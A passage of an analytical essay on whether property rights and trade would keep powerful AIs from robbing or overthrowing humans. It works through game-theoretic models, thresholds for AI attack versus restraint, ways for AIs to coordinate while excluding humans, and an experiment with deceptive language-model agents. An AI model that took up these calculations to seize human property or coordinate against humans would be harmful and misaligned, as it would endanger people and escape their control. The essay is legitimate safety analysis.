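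Salib and Goldstein doubt that a simple ban on deleting AIs would fix this. The ban could work with the numbers in the table. Humans would make AIs work for them but treat them well enough that obeying was worth 1,500 to the AIs, more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and humans would keep 3,500. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the ban works, because making obedience worth more than 1,000 to the AIs would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving AIs alone. AIs would also have reason to expect humans to repeal a law that made humans give up so much.

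Contracts are different because they create wealth. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computer time, and each side would get something it values more than what it gives up. In the model, each completed deal is worth 3 to each side. A side could gain 5,000 by attacking, but only once, and after 1,667 deals it would have earned 5,001. The AIs need property rights too, since a contract is worth little if somebody can seize the payment. Property would also give them something to lose, which Grafen's desperados lack.

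The sum leaves out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more deals before trade wins, but that is true only for a very patient AI. If each deal counts for 0.06% less than the one before, 3 per deal forever adds up to 5,000, the value of a successful attack. With any steeper discount, endless trade is worth less than attacking. The risk that trade will end has the same effect. If there is more than a 0.06% chance after each deal that humans will have nothing left to sell, an AI that counts only its winnings should attack now. The exact figures don't matter, as Salib and Goldstein say, but peace requires future trade to be worth more than everything there is to seize.

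Even when both sides gain a lot from trade, peace isn't automatic. In Salib and Goldstein's solved game, each side should trade if it expects the other to trade and attack if it expects an attack, so there are two stable outcomes. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, an AI should trade only if it thinks humans are more than 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 14,000, a 10% chance is enough. Law can help as a focal point, because granting AIs rights publicly signals that humans intend to trade.

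Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade goes with peace among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less violence between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases each side could hurt the other and had something to sell, which may not be true of humans and a superintelligence.

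They also quote a historian's account of Portugal that fits their theory less well. It shows that people who are useful to a society can still be robbed by a part of it that gains from doing so. The Inquisition there seized the assets of rich merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones, and trade suffered. The country would have been richer if it had left its merchants alone, but the inquisitors kept the confiscated goods and other people bore most of the loss.

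The model treats all humans as one player, so it doesn't distinguish a nurse whose work an AI wants to buy from a teacher who sells nothing. A real AI could tell them apart, trade with the nurse and rob the teacher. To prevent this, the nurse and others like her would have to be willing to stop trading with the AI if it robbed the teacher.

Salib and Goldstein claim only that AI rights help with "moderate-power" systems, which are strong enough to threaten humanity but not to win easily. They would therefore deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves freely. If the first AIs considered for rights can already win easily, they write, "We are dead either way." They do think some superintelligent systems could still count as moderate-power, because even a system that beats humans at everything might want to hire them.

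### Gains from trade without a living wage

That hope depends on humans selling their labour. They could also sell resources, but Salib and Goldstein accept that this would give AIs a reason for peace only until the resources were sold.

The argument about labour relies on comparative advantage. One party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than the other by doing it, even if the other is better at everything. In the argument's example, Alice is a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500. In the same way, an AI that cared only about finding prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers and spend its computing power on primes.

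This kind of trade leaves both sides better off, but Betty's fee may still be too low to live on. An employer won't pay more for a job than it would cost to get it done another way, and that can be less than the worker needs to survive. This is why people stopped keeping most working horses, even though a horse can still pull a cart.

As a rough example, suppose energy is the only thing in short supply. A ruler that made food from electricity at 10% efficiency would need about 24 kilowatt-hours a day to feed one person. If a robot can do a person's daily work with 5 kilowatt-hours, the ruler will pay a human worker at most 5 kilowatt-hours a day, which buys about a fifth of the food she needs. She still gains from the trade, but she starves unless she has another income.

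Salib and Goldstein accept this case. They write that if energy is what limits the AI, it will have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They are more hopeful about a shortage of chips, because people don't need chips to live. Suppose the robot also uses computing time that the AI values at 100 kilowatt-hours. The AI would then pay up to 105 kilowatt-hours for a day of human work, more than four times what the worker needs for food.

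The outcome then depends on which shortage lasts. Salib and Goldstein expect powerful AIs to overcome energy shortages, perhaps with fusion reactors, and to be short of chips instead. That could well be true in the early years, but it seems doubtful over a longer period, because an AI economy could build more chip factories until computing cost little more than the materials and power it uses. Land and the planet's capacity to shed waste heat are much harder to expand. While the ruler is confined to Earth, both are likely to stay scarce, and people can't live without either.

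A living wage wouldn't secure peace either. Comparative advantage guarantees only that trade is worth something to the AI, and the AI compares that with what it could take by force. If the value of each deal in the model dropped from 3 to 0.003, the AI would need about 1.67 million deals to gain as much as it would from an attack.

According to the trade argument, AIs have a reason to leave people's property alone because human labour is valuable. If that value collapses, people would lose this protection along with their wages, just when they most need property to live on.

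### Promises made before power shifts

Humans might try to get AIs to agree to respect human property permanently while humans are still the stronger side. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why agreements like this can fail. He asked why rational states ever fight, since war destroys things they could have divided. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one party will later be able to gain by breaking it.

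In an example from Salib and Goldstein, humans and AIs each have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of everything. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both should prefer a peaceful split that gives each more than 40%.

If the AIs have a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of what is at stake, they expect 79.2% from fighting. They will accept no less in peace, so humans can keep at most 20.8%. If the AIs are certain to win and the war would destroy only 1%, humans can keep at most 1%. As the AIs' chance of winning approaches certainty, the most humans can keep falls to the share a war would destroy. This is why Salib and Goldstein suggest emergency systems that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. Such a system would greatly reduce what AIs gain by winning, and the burden on humans might be modest.

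Now suppose the odds change over time. The world produces 100 a year for ten years, and a war would permanently reduce that to 80. Humans have a 60% chance of winning this year, but only 1% from next year on. If they fight now, they can expect 48 a year, or 480 in all. If they wait, they can have at most the full 100 this year and 20.8 in each of the next nine years, or about 287 in all, so they should fight now.

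Both sides would do better than war by splitting everything evenly for ten years. Each would get 500, whereas humans expect 480 from war and the AIs expect 320. But from the second year the AIs could demand 79.2 a year instead of 50, and nobody could stop them. Humans who foresee this have no reason to accept the deal, even if the AIs intend to keep it when they sign.

An ordinary contract can't solve the problem. Salib and Goldstein point out that if AIs broke an agreement not to overthrow humanity, no court would be left to hear the case, and perhaps no humans left to bring it. They argue that trade avoids this problem because both sides gain from each deal as it happens. But that works only as long as AIs want what humans sell. If humans can foresee a time when AIs won't, they have the same reason to strike early, and the AIs have a reason to expect it.

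The teacher's claim to a galaxy is an extreme case of the commitment problem. She gave up shares today for something that far stronger machines would have to hand over in several million years. By then, only other machines could punish a refusal, and those machines would need their own reason to do so, such as the fear that their property might be taken next.

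## The argument that AIs would fear being next

Robin Hanson and Guive Assadi both think AIs could protect human property out of self-interest alone, which might keep humans safe even if they had no work to sell and no way to fight back. An AI that helped rob the weakest owners would then have to live in a world where the strong rob the weak, and it might not always be one of the strong.

### A country to retire in

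Hanson's comparison with choosing a country to retire in comes from a 2009 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He had asked his law and economics students what sort of future robots they would want, and most chose weak ones that were stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. Experts at a workshop accepted powerful robots but wanted them to have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were worrying about the wrong thing. He argued that people who had to emigrate would choose a country for its cheap goods, demand for their skills, and protection from theft and violence, not because its people were sickly fools or because of how they answered a survey about values. Someone choosing a country to retire in might care less about demand for their skills but would still need the protection.

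Hanson wrote that while robots are not vastly more capable than people, humans should want them as productive, law-abiding partners. Once robots are far ahead, humans are in the retiree's position and mostly need robots to respect property. He added that the robots must keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with humans. If they do, human savings should buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson repeated his April 2010 advice to share peacekeeping institutions with the machines and play down the distinction between "them" and "us".

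The philosopher David Chalmers worried in a paper on superintelligence that such systems would compete with people for things of value and would not defer to them. Hanson (2012), in *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict*, replied that generations have always had this conflict. The old grow weak while the young grow more capable, and in a market economy the old protect themselves by saving in middle age so that others will owe them later. He proposed strict legal enforcement of retirement contracts and of bequest contracts, which pay later generations to keep up some loyalty after the payer has died. Hanson argued that if courts enforced these contracts simply and consistently, our descendants would hesitate to break them, because the damage might spread to the other contracts that hold their society together.

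Hanson later quoted two of the objections Chalmers (2012) raised in *The singularity*, a reply to his commentators. The first is that humans may have too little to offer to make up for what AIs would gain by taking another path. The second is that AIs may have little incentive to respect human law. Chalmers thought both problems came from a difference in power far greater than the one between young and old.

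Hanson, in *When Is "Soon"?*, replied that a huge difference in power between distant generations is nothing new. He argued that past conflicts were manageable because neighbouring generations had roughly equal power, and that this could stay true even if generations came much faster. He imagined a world where the industrial revolution had never happened, but people could preserve brains in plastic and revive them much later. He asked whether conflict between generations would suddenly become unmanageable if a few members of each generation woke up at various points over the next thousand generations.

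The answer is probably no for the society that wakes them. But the teacher is in the sleeper's position. Our ancestors never had to rely on the goodwill of people a thousand generations later, because they were dead by then. The teacher would need each generation of AIs to honour a claim she can't enforce. The rough equality of neighbouring generations helps her only if each one thinks its treatment of her affects how the next will treat it.

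### Forty-nine states and Alaska

Assadi tries to show why an AI would fear being next by asking why the other 49 states don't take Alaska's wealth. He puts that wealth at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other states have the votes to amend the Constitution and strip Alaskans of every right, and they would easily win a war. Affection for Alaskans is part of the reason they don't, but the larger part, in his view, is that Americans who saw a whole state lose everything would stop trusting that their own property was safe.

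The loot, divided equally, would come to about $3,000 for each person in the other states. Assadi weighs two harms against this gain. Any of the robbers might be robbed next, and even those who never lose anything would find less to buy, because people who expect to lose their earnings stop working and investing. His main real-world example is Russia after 1917.

His AIs would reason like the pastor Martin Niemöller, who wrote the poem "First They Came." Niemöller initially supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He turned against the regime when it went further than he had assumed it would and began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including some in his own congregation.

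Assadi doesn't think AIs need any instinct for property to reason this way, since humans don't seem to have a strong one. Hunter-gatherers typically expect a good hunter to share his kills, and they ridicule, shun and sometimes kill one who refuses. Assadi argues that property became secure in large societies because it solves a coordination problem. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could take a job, invest its wages and buy paperclips, if it expected to get more of them that way than through a risky revolution. But the hunter-gatherer example is awkward for him in one respect, because it shows that a group can keep taking from its members for a very long time without falling apart, as long as everyone knows the rule.

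The argument makes four claims:

1. Many AIs exist, with separate aims, and none of them can rule alone.
2. Each AI expects to be weak or obsolete one day, at a time when it still owns property.
3. If AIs rob humans, each of them becomes more likely to be a later victim.
4. That added danger costs each AI more than its share of the loot is worth.

Assadi accepts that the argument fails for a single ruler, which would have nobody to fear. A reader of Overcoming Bias made the same point to Hanson and added that any law shared with robots would need effective ways to stop power from becoming centralised.

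### Why the AIs would have to own something

An AI that owns nothing can't fear losing its property. So Assadi wants AIs to have the right to earn wages, refuse tasks, make contracts and own anything a human can own, such as stocks or land. He wouldn't extend these rights to current chatbots, only to AIs whose goals stay fairly consistent from one situation to the next. Humans would no longer own AIs, but they could own the companies that make them, the suppliers of chips and data, and everything else.

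Unlike Salib and Goldstein, Assadi doesn't rely on AIs wanting to hire humans. He does expect a second benefit from AI property rights, which is that they would give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment. A company that has to pay its AIs can recover the cost of training them only if they choose to hand some of the money back. On AXRP, Filan objected that companies already have a reason to solve alignment, since an AI without rights might revolt. Assadi answered that the company would bear only part of that danger. He said that after Nat Turner's 1831 slave rebellion in Virginia, someone compared slaveholding to running a tiger farm, which may be profitable for the farmer but endangers the whole neighbourhood. If AIs were paid wages, a company that built a badly aligned one would itself lose money, because the AI could keep what it earned.

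Filan also wondered who would build an expensive AI that could take its pay and leave. Assadi suggested training AIs to want to pay their makers, or letting the company keep a share of each AI's earnings. But if companies can train AIs to hand over their wages, Filan said, they can presumably train them to do anything else people want, and property rights become much less important. One of Hanson's readers had similarly asked why, if people can build robots to value the law, they wouldn't give them other good values too.

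Assadi answers that alignment would protect people at first, and property would take over as alignment faded. He thinks early AIs will be easy to align, but that values will drift over many generations as people and AIs copy some systems more than others. For this to work, AIs would have to build up substantial property before the drift became dangerous. It isn't clear that they would, since an AI that gladly gives its wages to its maker saves very little.

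### Three grades of AI

Filan mainly worried that the usual reasons for having property, to encourage work and investment and to help workers coordinate, don't seem to cover humans who produce nothing. He also thought Alaska was too easy a case, because Alaskans would put up some fight and other Americans can see that they are in much the same position as Alaskans.

In reply, Assadi imagined a ranking with humans at the bottom and three grades of AI above them, from A (the weakest) to C (the best). All three grades do useful work. If the AIs robbed humans, he said, the A AIs would notice that they were now at the bottom.

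Filan suggested that the AIs could instead follow a rule of protecting only those who produce. This would protect A AIs, which are still working, but not humans. Assadi thought A AIs would reject that rule because they will stop being useful too. They would then have savings but no work, like the humans they helped to rob, and the rule would no longer protect them.

This is a good reply if A AIs look far enough ahead and care about what happens to them after their working lives. Assadi speculated that AIs might want to retire, much as some start-up founders work hard for ten years hoping to buy a yacht, but he didn't want to rely on this. Filan pointed out that a company building an AI worker would prefer one that didn't want to retire. An AI that wants paperclips has a different reason to care, because its savings can still be used to buy paperclips after it loses its job. However, if a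 newer AI with the same goal replaces it, the old one can hand over its savings and lose nothing by becoming obsolete, so the AIs with the most to fear are those whose successors have different goals.

### AIs that never become obsolete

An AI that can keep improving itself may never fall to the bottom of the ladder. Assadi asked why humans couldn't be improved too, so they could keep their place in the economy. Filan thought this would be harder because brains didn't evolve to be updated, while engineers can design AIs for updates and inspect every part of them. Assadi replied that copying a human brain into software would remove some of the difference, and that humans would only have to be upgradable enough to stay in the economy, not as easy to upgrade as AIs. Even so, this would help the teacher only if she were willing to be upgraded.

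Progress might also end. Filan could imagine AIs eventually getting all the performance that physics allows from each atom. Assadi thought this was a long way off, and that the economy could keep changing even then. Companies have become more productive partly through better management, which has no obvious physical limit. Fashions also change, and the AIs best at making one children's bracelet might not be the best at making the next, so even a perfect engineer could lose its job. That seems a weak reason for fear, because an AI that could master engine design could presumably learn to make a different bracelet.

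A known final grade of AI would undermine restraint long before AIs reached it, even if it were centuries away. Suppose every AI knows that C AIs are the last grade and will never need anyone else. C AIs then have no reason to hold back, and they will rob everyone below them. B AIs can foresee that they will lose their property whether or not they spare A AIs. Since sparing A AIs gives them no protection, they may as well rob A AIs first. A AIs can reason the same way about humans.

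Uncertainty about which generation of AIs will be the last slows this down, because each generation has some reason to behave well in case a stronger one follows. That reason weakens as AIs grow more confident that no stronger generation will follow, and the most confident AIs would also be the ones best able to rob everyone else.

### A strike by the weaker AIs

Assadi also argues that the AIs at the top may still depend on others. In Filan's example, the best AIs do 60% of all work and can never become obsolete, weaker AIs do the other 40%, and humans do none. If the best AIs rob humans, the weaker ones may fear being robbed next and go on strike, or at least demand higher pay.

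The threat could work if humans own little. Suppose humans receive 1% of all income and the weaker AIs receive 40%. A 2.5% pay rise for the weaker AIs would then cost as much as the best AIs could gain by taking all human income. If humans receive 10%, the pay rise would have to be 25% to match the gain.

Filan objected that the best AIs could kill the weaker ones and run more copies of themselves on the captured computers. Human conquerors can't do this, since seizing Alaska doesn't produce more of the invaders. Assadi replied that computers are easier to wreck than land, so weaker AIs that expected an attack could threaten to destroy the data centres they run on. Filan thought more valuable computers would be better protected. Assadi doubted this, because early computers were kept in locked rooms and he has dropped his own many times. Filan answered that Assadi's computer isn't very important.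 Both men left the question open.

Assadi's more convincing point is that an efficient economy may always need small, cheap models for simple, repetitive jobs. The most capable AIs would gain little by killing the current small models, because they would have to replace them. But they could design the replacements to have no savings and no interest in striking. They could also offer the current models a share of the property taken from humans. Those models would have to decide whether to trust the offer, and they would go unpaid during a strike.

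### Would robbing humans frighten anyone else?

Human behavior gives some evidence about whether fear of being next restrains anyone. People who expect AIs to surpass humans could set a good example by sparing weaker animals. When Filan raised this on AXRP, Assadi replied that most people who eat pigs have never thought about how AIs might later treat them, whereas AIs will know from the start that better AIs are coming. He added that perhaps he should go back to being vegetarian. But people who work on AI risk have thought about it, and Filan's impression was that most of them still eat meat, though a smaller share than in the general population. This is weak evidence, because one person's diet will hardly change what AIs do. But an individual AI deciding whether to rob a human could reason the same way about its own example.

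The law of inheritance is a harder case for Hanson. He points out that ordinary interest rates would let the dead pay the living enormous sums to keep up old loyalties. A dollar invested at 4% above inflation grows to about $2,550 in 200 years. Yet he admits that the law enforces few such terms, because people dislike letting "dead hands" control later generations. This shows that a legal system can deny contract benefits to one group that can't object, without contract law breaking down or everyone else feeling unsafe. Hanson would say that this is why the practice needs to change before AIs inherit it. The argument depends heavily on whether AIs could single out living humans in the same way, which is a separate question.

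Even if robbing humans would frighten all AIs, they would still have to stop one another from doing it, because a lone thief keeps all the loot but bears only a small part of the harm to general trust. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and that after the first seizure the others would have less reason to hold back. If 100 AIs each had that chance independently, there would be about a 39% chance that at least one would do it. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" but thought AIs might police each other, since every owner has an interest in catching thieves. Human police forces work on the same principle, but they have less success against powerful thieves, and AI police would also have to count robbing a human as theft.

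The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), used the same 0.5% differently. He was criticising Hanson's *The Age of Em*, about a society of "ems", minds made by copying human brains into software. Hanson thought ordinary humans could reasonably hope to become that society's retirees, because ems would share legal and financial systems with humans and have many social ties to them. But ems think so fast that millennia pass for them in one human year. Caplan calculated that if each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of robbing humanity, the chance over a human year is around 40%, which implies about 100 generations.

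Hanson answered that he hadn't meant "a reasonable hope" to sound like "don't worry", and that he could say little about what would happen after the year or two his book covers. Caplan wasn't satisfied, since on his numbers humans were in serious danger within that first year.

If the teacher has 30 years to live, she would have to outlast about 3,000 generations of ems. To have a 90% chance of keeping her property, she would need the risk in each generation to be below about 1 in 28,000. This calculation assumes that the risk is the same in every generation, whatever earlier generations did, and Hanson has grounds to reject that. If a practice becomes more entrenched each time a generation honours it, the risk should fall over time. Fast turnover also gives each generation a stronger reason to fear the next. But the risk would have to fall very quickly to offset so many generations.

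### Are human retirees a fair comparison?

Millions of retirees live on savings and pensions, and the younger, stronger people who do the work don't rob them. That looks encouraging for humanity, but retirees have several kinds of protection that humans might lack among AIs.

Retirees have families who care about them. Hanson notes that natural selection gave people enough feeling for infants and elderly relatives to keep the species going, though not enough to stop them from killing both in severe shortages. Relatives can sometimes restrain even a brutal state. In 1941 Hitler officially halted a programme of killing disabled people after protests by churchmen and families, although the killing continued less openly. An AI would have no human relatives, and it would have no family feeling for humans unless its makers had given it something similar. Retirees in democracies also vote, and humans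 might have no vote that mattered in a society of AIs.

Expecting to grow old matters at least as much. Nearly every worker hopes to be a pensioner one day and can't upgrade herself to avoid ageing, so if she supports robbing the old, she will probably join the group being robbed. An AI will never become an elderly human, though it may join the wider group of owners who no longer produce anything. Fear of being next would protect humans only if the AI saw them as members of that group.

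Assadi doesn't want to rely much on the comparison, because humans have special norms about old people. Hanson relies on it more, but he points out that retirement promises aren't perfectly safe even among humans. He writes that strangers in rich countries usually keep them, though crime, fraud, taxation and very high inflation sometimes reduce what retirees receive. If AIs treated humans no worse than people treat pensioners, the teacher would probably keep most of her fund, but she couldn't count on keeping all of it.

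### How much fear would be enough

Assadi doesn't put numbers on the choice between robbing humans and holding back, but an invented example shows what that choice depends on. Suppose many equal AIs can rob humans at no cost and split the loot evenly. The robbery adds a probability *p* that each AI will later lose everything it owned beforehand, though it keeps its share of the loot in any case.

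If humans hold a fraction *h* of all wealth, the AIs hold 1 − *h*. By taking the humans' share, the AIs together gain *h*, but they add a risk *p* of later losing their own share, for an expected loss of *p*(1 − *h*). They do better by holding back when *p*(1 − *h*) is greater than *h*, or when *p* is greater than *h*/(1 − *h*). If humans hold 1% of all wealth, the added risk must be above about 1% for the AIs to do better by holding back. If humans hold 10%, it must be above about 11%. If they hold half, it would have to be above 100%, so holding back is never the better choice.

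These results change if the robbery also destroys some fraction of all wealth, including the loot, because owners stop investing and trading. The table gives the added risk above which the AIs should not carry out the robbery.

| Humans' share of all wealth | No damage to trade | Robbery destroys 5% of all wealth | Robbery destroys 20% of all wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | restraint pays at any risk | restraint pays at any risk |
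| 10% | 11% | 6% | restraint pays at any risk |
| 25% | 33% | 28% | 8% |
| 50% | never pays | 95% | 75% |

When the damage is greater than the humans' share, even AIs that feel perfectly safe should leave humans alone. If humans hold 1% of everything, the AIs would have to be confident that taking it would do almost no harm to their own economy. Alaska fits this part of the table, since it holds less than 1% of American wealth. But the damage could be close to zero if AIs can see that taking property from idle humans leaves everyone else's incentives unchanged, as Filan suspected.

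The calculation favors humans more if the seized property is at risk along with everything else. If trade is not damaged, the threshold then equals the humans' share (1%, 10%, 25% or 50%).

The argument is much weaker if the AIs aren't equal. Suppose humans hold 1% of all wealth, and a gang of strong AIs that holds 2% takes all of the humans' share. The gang increases its wealth by half, so it should hold back only if the robbery adds more than a 50% chance of losing what it had before. Even if the robbery destroyed 5% of everyone's wealth, the gang would still come out ahead, with 2.85% of the original total instead of 2%. The other AIs would bear nearly all the damage and would have to do the policing.

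The humans' share of property would also change over time. At the start, humans own almost everything, and no added risk can deter AIs that own nothing. Assadi expects AIs to earn more than humans, invest their wages and end up with most of the world's property whatever people do. As the humans' share shrank, they would become less tempting to rob. The dangerous period would come if AIs could win while humans still owned a large part of the economy.

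So the argument conflicts with the future Trammell and Patel describe, where nearly all income goes to the people who own the machines. The more of the gains from AI human investors kept, the more there would be to steal and the less the AIs would have of their own to protect. If Assadi is right, the teacher is safest when her fund is a tiny part of a very large economy that belongs mostly to machines.

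### Assadi's estimates

When Filan asked for a number, Assadi put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction or slavery at 5 to 10% if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He said a big part of the remaining risk comes from one AI, or a tightly coordinated society of AIs, getting so far ahead that it no longer needs anyone else's economy. He said property rights can't do much about that and suggested other measures, such as punitive damages for companies that nearly cause an intelligence explosion.

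These are quick spoken guesses, but they show how confident he is in the rest of the argument. He gives a software intelligence explosion a 5 to 10% chance of happening. If most explosions ended badly, they would account for most of his total risk estimate, leaving only a few percentage points for a world of many AIs. That seems too low, because the argument holds in such a world only if AIs expect to become obsolete, see the humans they might rob as similar to themselves, and catch the AIs that steal. Filan raised serious doubts about each condition.

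Assadi's estimates also cover only catastrophes. He expects a future with many mixed societies of humans and AIs, where wars and revolutions continue and some people lose their property. The teacher could lose her house and her fund in such a future, and he would still count it as one in which humanity had avoided disaster.

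## Whether AIs could keep property among themselves and leave humans out

AIs could respect one another's property while taking everything that belongs to people. An AI that sees others rob a human might not conclude that it could be next, just as a butcher's customers don't take his killing of pigs as a sign that he will mistreat them.

### The hen and the city of mice

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting humans' property. Someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't decide that the farmer is a thief and stop dealing with him. Two AIs could likewise agree not to touch each other's things without a bargain. If humans couldn't put up much of a fight, the AIs wouldn't need to agree that most of Earth belongs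 to humans. Yudkowsky and Soares expect all AIs to strongly prefer this arrangement to a "joint hallucination" in which slow and stupid primates own nearly everything.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city that belongs mostly to mice on the day it is founded. The mice are ordinary, and they make the city's big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it. The law requires the human residents to obey and to use the property for the mice's benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know when or how this would end, but they predict that the humans would end up with almost all the power because the starting position is so unstable.

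The comparison with a hen is imperfect because hens have never legally owned property, so a farmer who takes a hen's eggs doesn't weaken any legal protection his neighbours rely on. Humans already own property, and under Assadi's proposal AIs would own theirs under the same law. A closer comparison would be a court that removed one class of owners from the property register, which could well worry the other owners.

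The mice do have legal title, so their city is closer to the AI case. But they also give the orders and own most of the property. If they owned one barn, and the law only required people to leave it alone, the arrangement might last for a long time, because people would gain so little by breaking it. The example is therefore a much stronger objection to Trammell and Patel's future, where humans own almost everything, than to Assadi's.

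### What a rule for AIs only would need

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if AIs can easily switch to a different focal point. Besides rights for a single superintelligence, he considers property rights for those with superhuman skill at coordination and property rights for AIs simply because they are AIs.

A rule that leaves humans out needs a boundary everyone can see. "AIs only" is clear, at least while nearly everyone is plainly either a person or a program. It would also protect obsolete AIs, which would lose protection under Filan's suggestion that AIs protect only those who produce. "Skilled coordinators only" is vaguer because skill comes in degrees, and a middling AI couldn't be sure it would still qualify after the next round of improvements.

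AIs would also need some assurance that the group whose property is protected won't shrink again, because a weak AI that has just watched stronger ones exclude humans may suspect that it will be next. The earlier model, in which equal AIs split the loot, shows roughly how much assurance would be enough. If humans hold 10% of all wealth and the robbery doesn't damage trade, the AIs gain as long as it raises their risk of later losing their own property by less than about 11 percentage points. Suppose it would raise that risk by 30 points if the AIs had no way to reassure one another. A method that removed two-thirds of the added risk would leave the AIs better off. If humans held only 1% of wealth, the method would have to remove about 97%.

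Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than people do, and disputes only the "extreme view" that their coordination problems will vanish. But the AIs in this example only need to reduce those problems, and how much they need to reduce them depends on how much there is to steal.

### Reading another mind

The most direct way for an AI to reassure another that it doesn't plan to steal would be to let the other inspect its mind. Yudkowsky and Soares think this may be possible. An AI whose mind was hard to read could redesign itself to be readable. They think this would be worth the considerable effort, because many new deals become possible once nobody can break them.

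Assadi objects that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and resemble brains more than software with provable behaviour. He isn't even sure that sharing weights, the numbers that determine what a network does, would give AIs an advantage over humans, since scanners can examine human brains too.

This last doubt is hard to accept. Anyone with an AI's weights and enough computing power can test it as often as they like, whereas a brain scan doesn't produce a working copy of the person. Assadi himself told AXRP that he would love to simulate a possible business partner in a thousand situations to see whether the man would defraud him. If the man was honest in all of them, Assadi could be 95% confident that he would commit fraud in fewer than 0.3% of such situations. Filan added that engineers can also log the data and settings that went into an AI.

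Simulated tests are useful only if the AI can't distinguish them from real deals, and a chance to seize the world's property may be hard to fake. The inspector also has to know that the tested copy is the one running the factories, and that nobody will retrain it after the test.

### Building a referee, or becoming one mind

Two AIs that couldn't read each other might design a third that both trust. Assadi calls this a treaty bot and finds it the most intriguing of the proposals. The two would agree on terms, build the bot together while checking each other's work, and then give it enough power that neither could defy it.

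Each of these steps can fail. Assadi points out that one party could hide a back door in the design, and that a less sophisticated party might not be able to inspect the design properly. The handover is also a commitment problem, because whichever AI gives up its weapons last can change its mind. Handing over power in small steps would make backing out less tempting.

Yudkowsky and Soares think such deals would leave humans out mainly because the parties would need to inspect the design. They doubt that people could design a trustworthy mind themselves, or tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them. People could hire an AI to inspect the design for them, but they would first have to check that the AI was loyal to them, which is just as hard.

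However, the same problem would exclude many AIs. If only the best AIs can inspect a treaty bot, those just below them are in much the same position as humans and have a reason to resist the first robbery. A group limited to capable inspectors is therefore less stable than a group of all AIs, because each advance in design could exclude some of its members.

AIs could also merge into a single mind that pursues all their goals in agreed proportions, which would leave nobody to break the agreement. Assadi told AXRP that merging seemed to him like something people discuss because it sounds cool. The closest thing he knew of was averaging the weights of two networks of the same size, and he doubted that anyone used it in a product, but this is an objection to only one present-day technique. AIs would merge to avoid a destructive conflict. If a war destroyed 20% of everything, two equally strong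 AIs could each expect 40% from fighting, compared with 50% from merging.

Agreeing on each AI's share might be harder than the merger itself. Assadi notes that private information, like commitment problems, can stop rational parties from reaching a deal. One of the two AIs might say it has a 70% chance of winning, in which case it would expect 56% from a war and refuse an even split. It may be telling the truth, but proving it might require revealing weapons that the other side could then prepare for. Its rival would have reason to demand proof, because if unproven claims won concessions, every AI would make them. Mutual inspection could settle the matter, but each AI would have to expose its secrets before knowing its share.

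### Programs that read each other

AIs might get some assurance without understanding each other's minds. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considered a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move, and each program can read the other's text. One such program cooperates if the other is identical to itself and defects otherwise.

Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its victim gets 0. If both players submit the program above, the texts match, both cooperate, and each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, even though they play only once and no court enforces the result. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

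The scheme is brittle because the program cooperates only with what Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, calls "an exact copy", so a single extra space would prevent cooperation. But it works on opaque networks, since a computer can compare two files without interpreting either. Copies of the same model could use it immediately. AIs of different kinds would first have to agree on a shared program to govern their property, in effect a simple treaty bot. They would also need a guarantee that each of them carries out the move its program picks, which Tennenholtz assumes.

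Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that any number of players can sustain any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure for itself with all the others against it. They do this by adopting a program under which they all follow an agreed plan and together punish any one player who submits a different program.

This result doesn't favour either side of the dispute about property, because AIs could use such programs to enforce a rule that protects human owners or one that excludes them. But it guarantees humans almost nothing, because people could secure close to zero with every AI against them, and an outcome that leaves them with that little meets the condition. If people can't submit a program that AIs would accept, they aren't players in the game, and the condition doesn't cover them.

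### Experiments with language models

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models play games of this kind. They first showed models the code of 239 programs that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden and 84% when the researchers had scrambled every name in the code.

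Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. The agents could revise their programs over ten stages, and the researchers ran each match ten times. They told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents took moderate advantage of the cooperative ones, but didn't do substantially better than their opponents. The researchers also simulated a population in which successful types multiply. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperators was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the agents told only to maximise their score took over.

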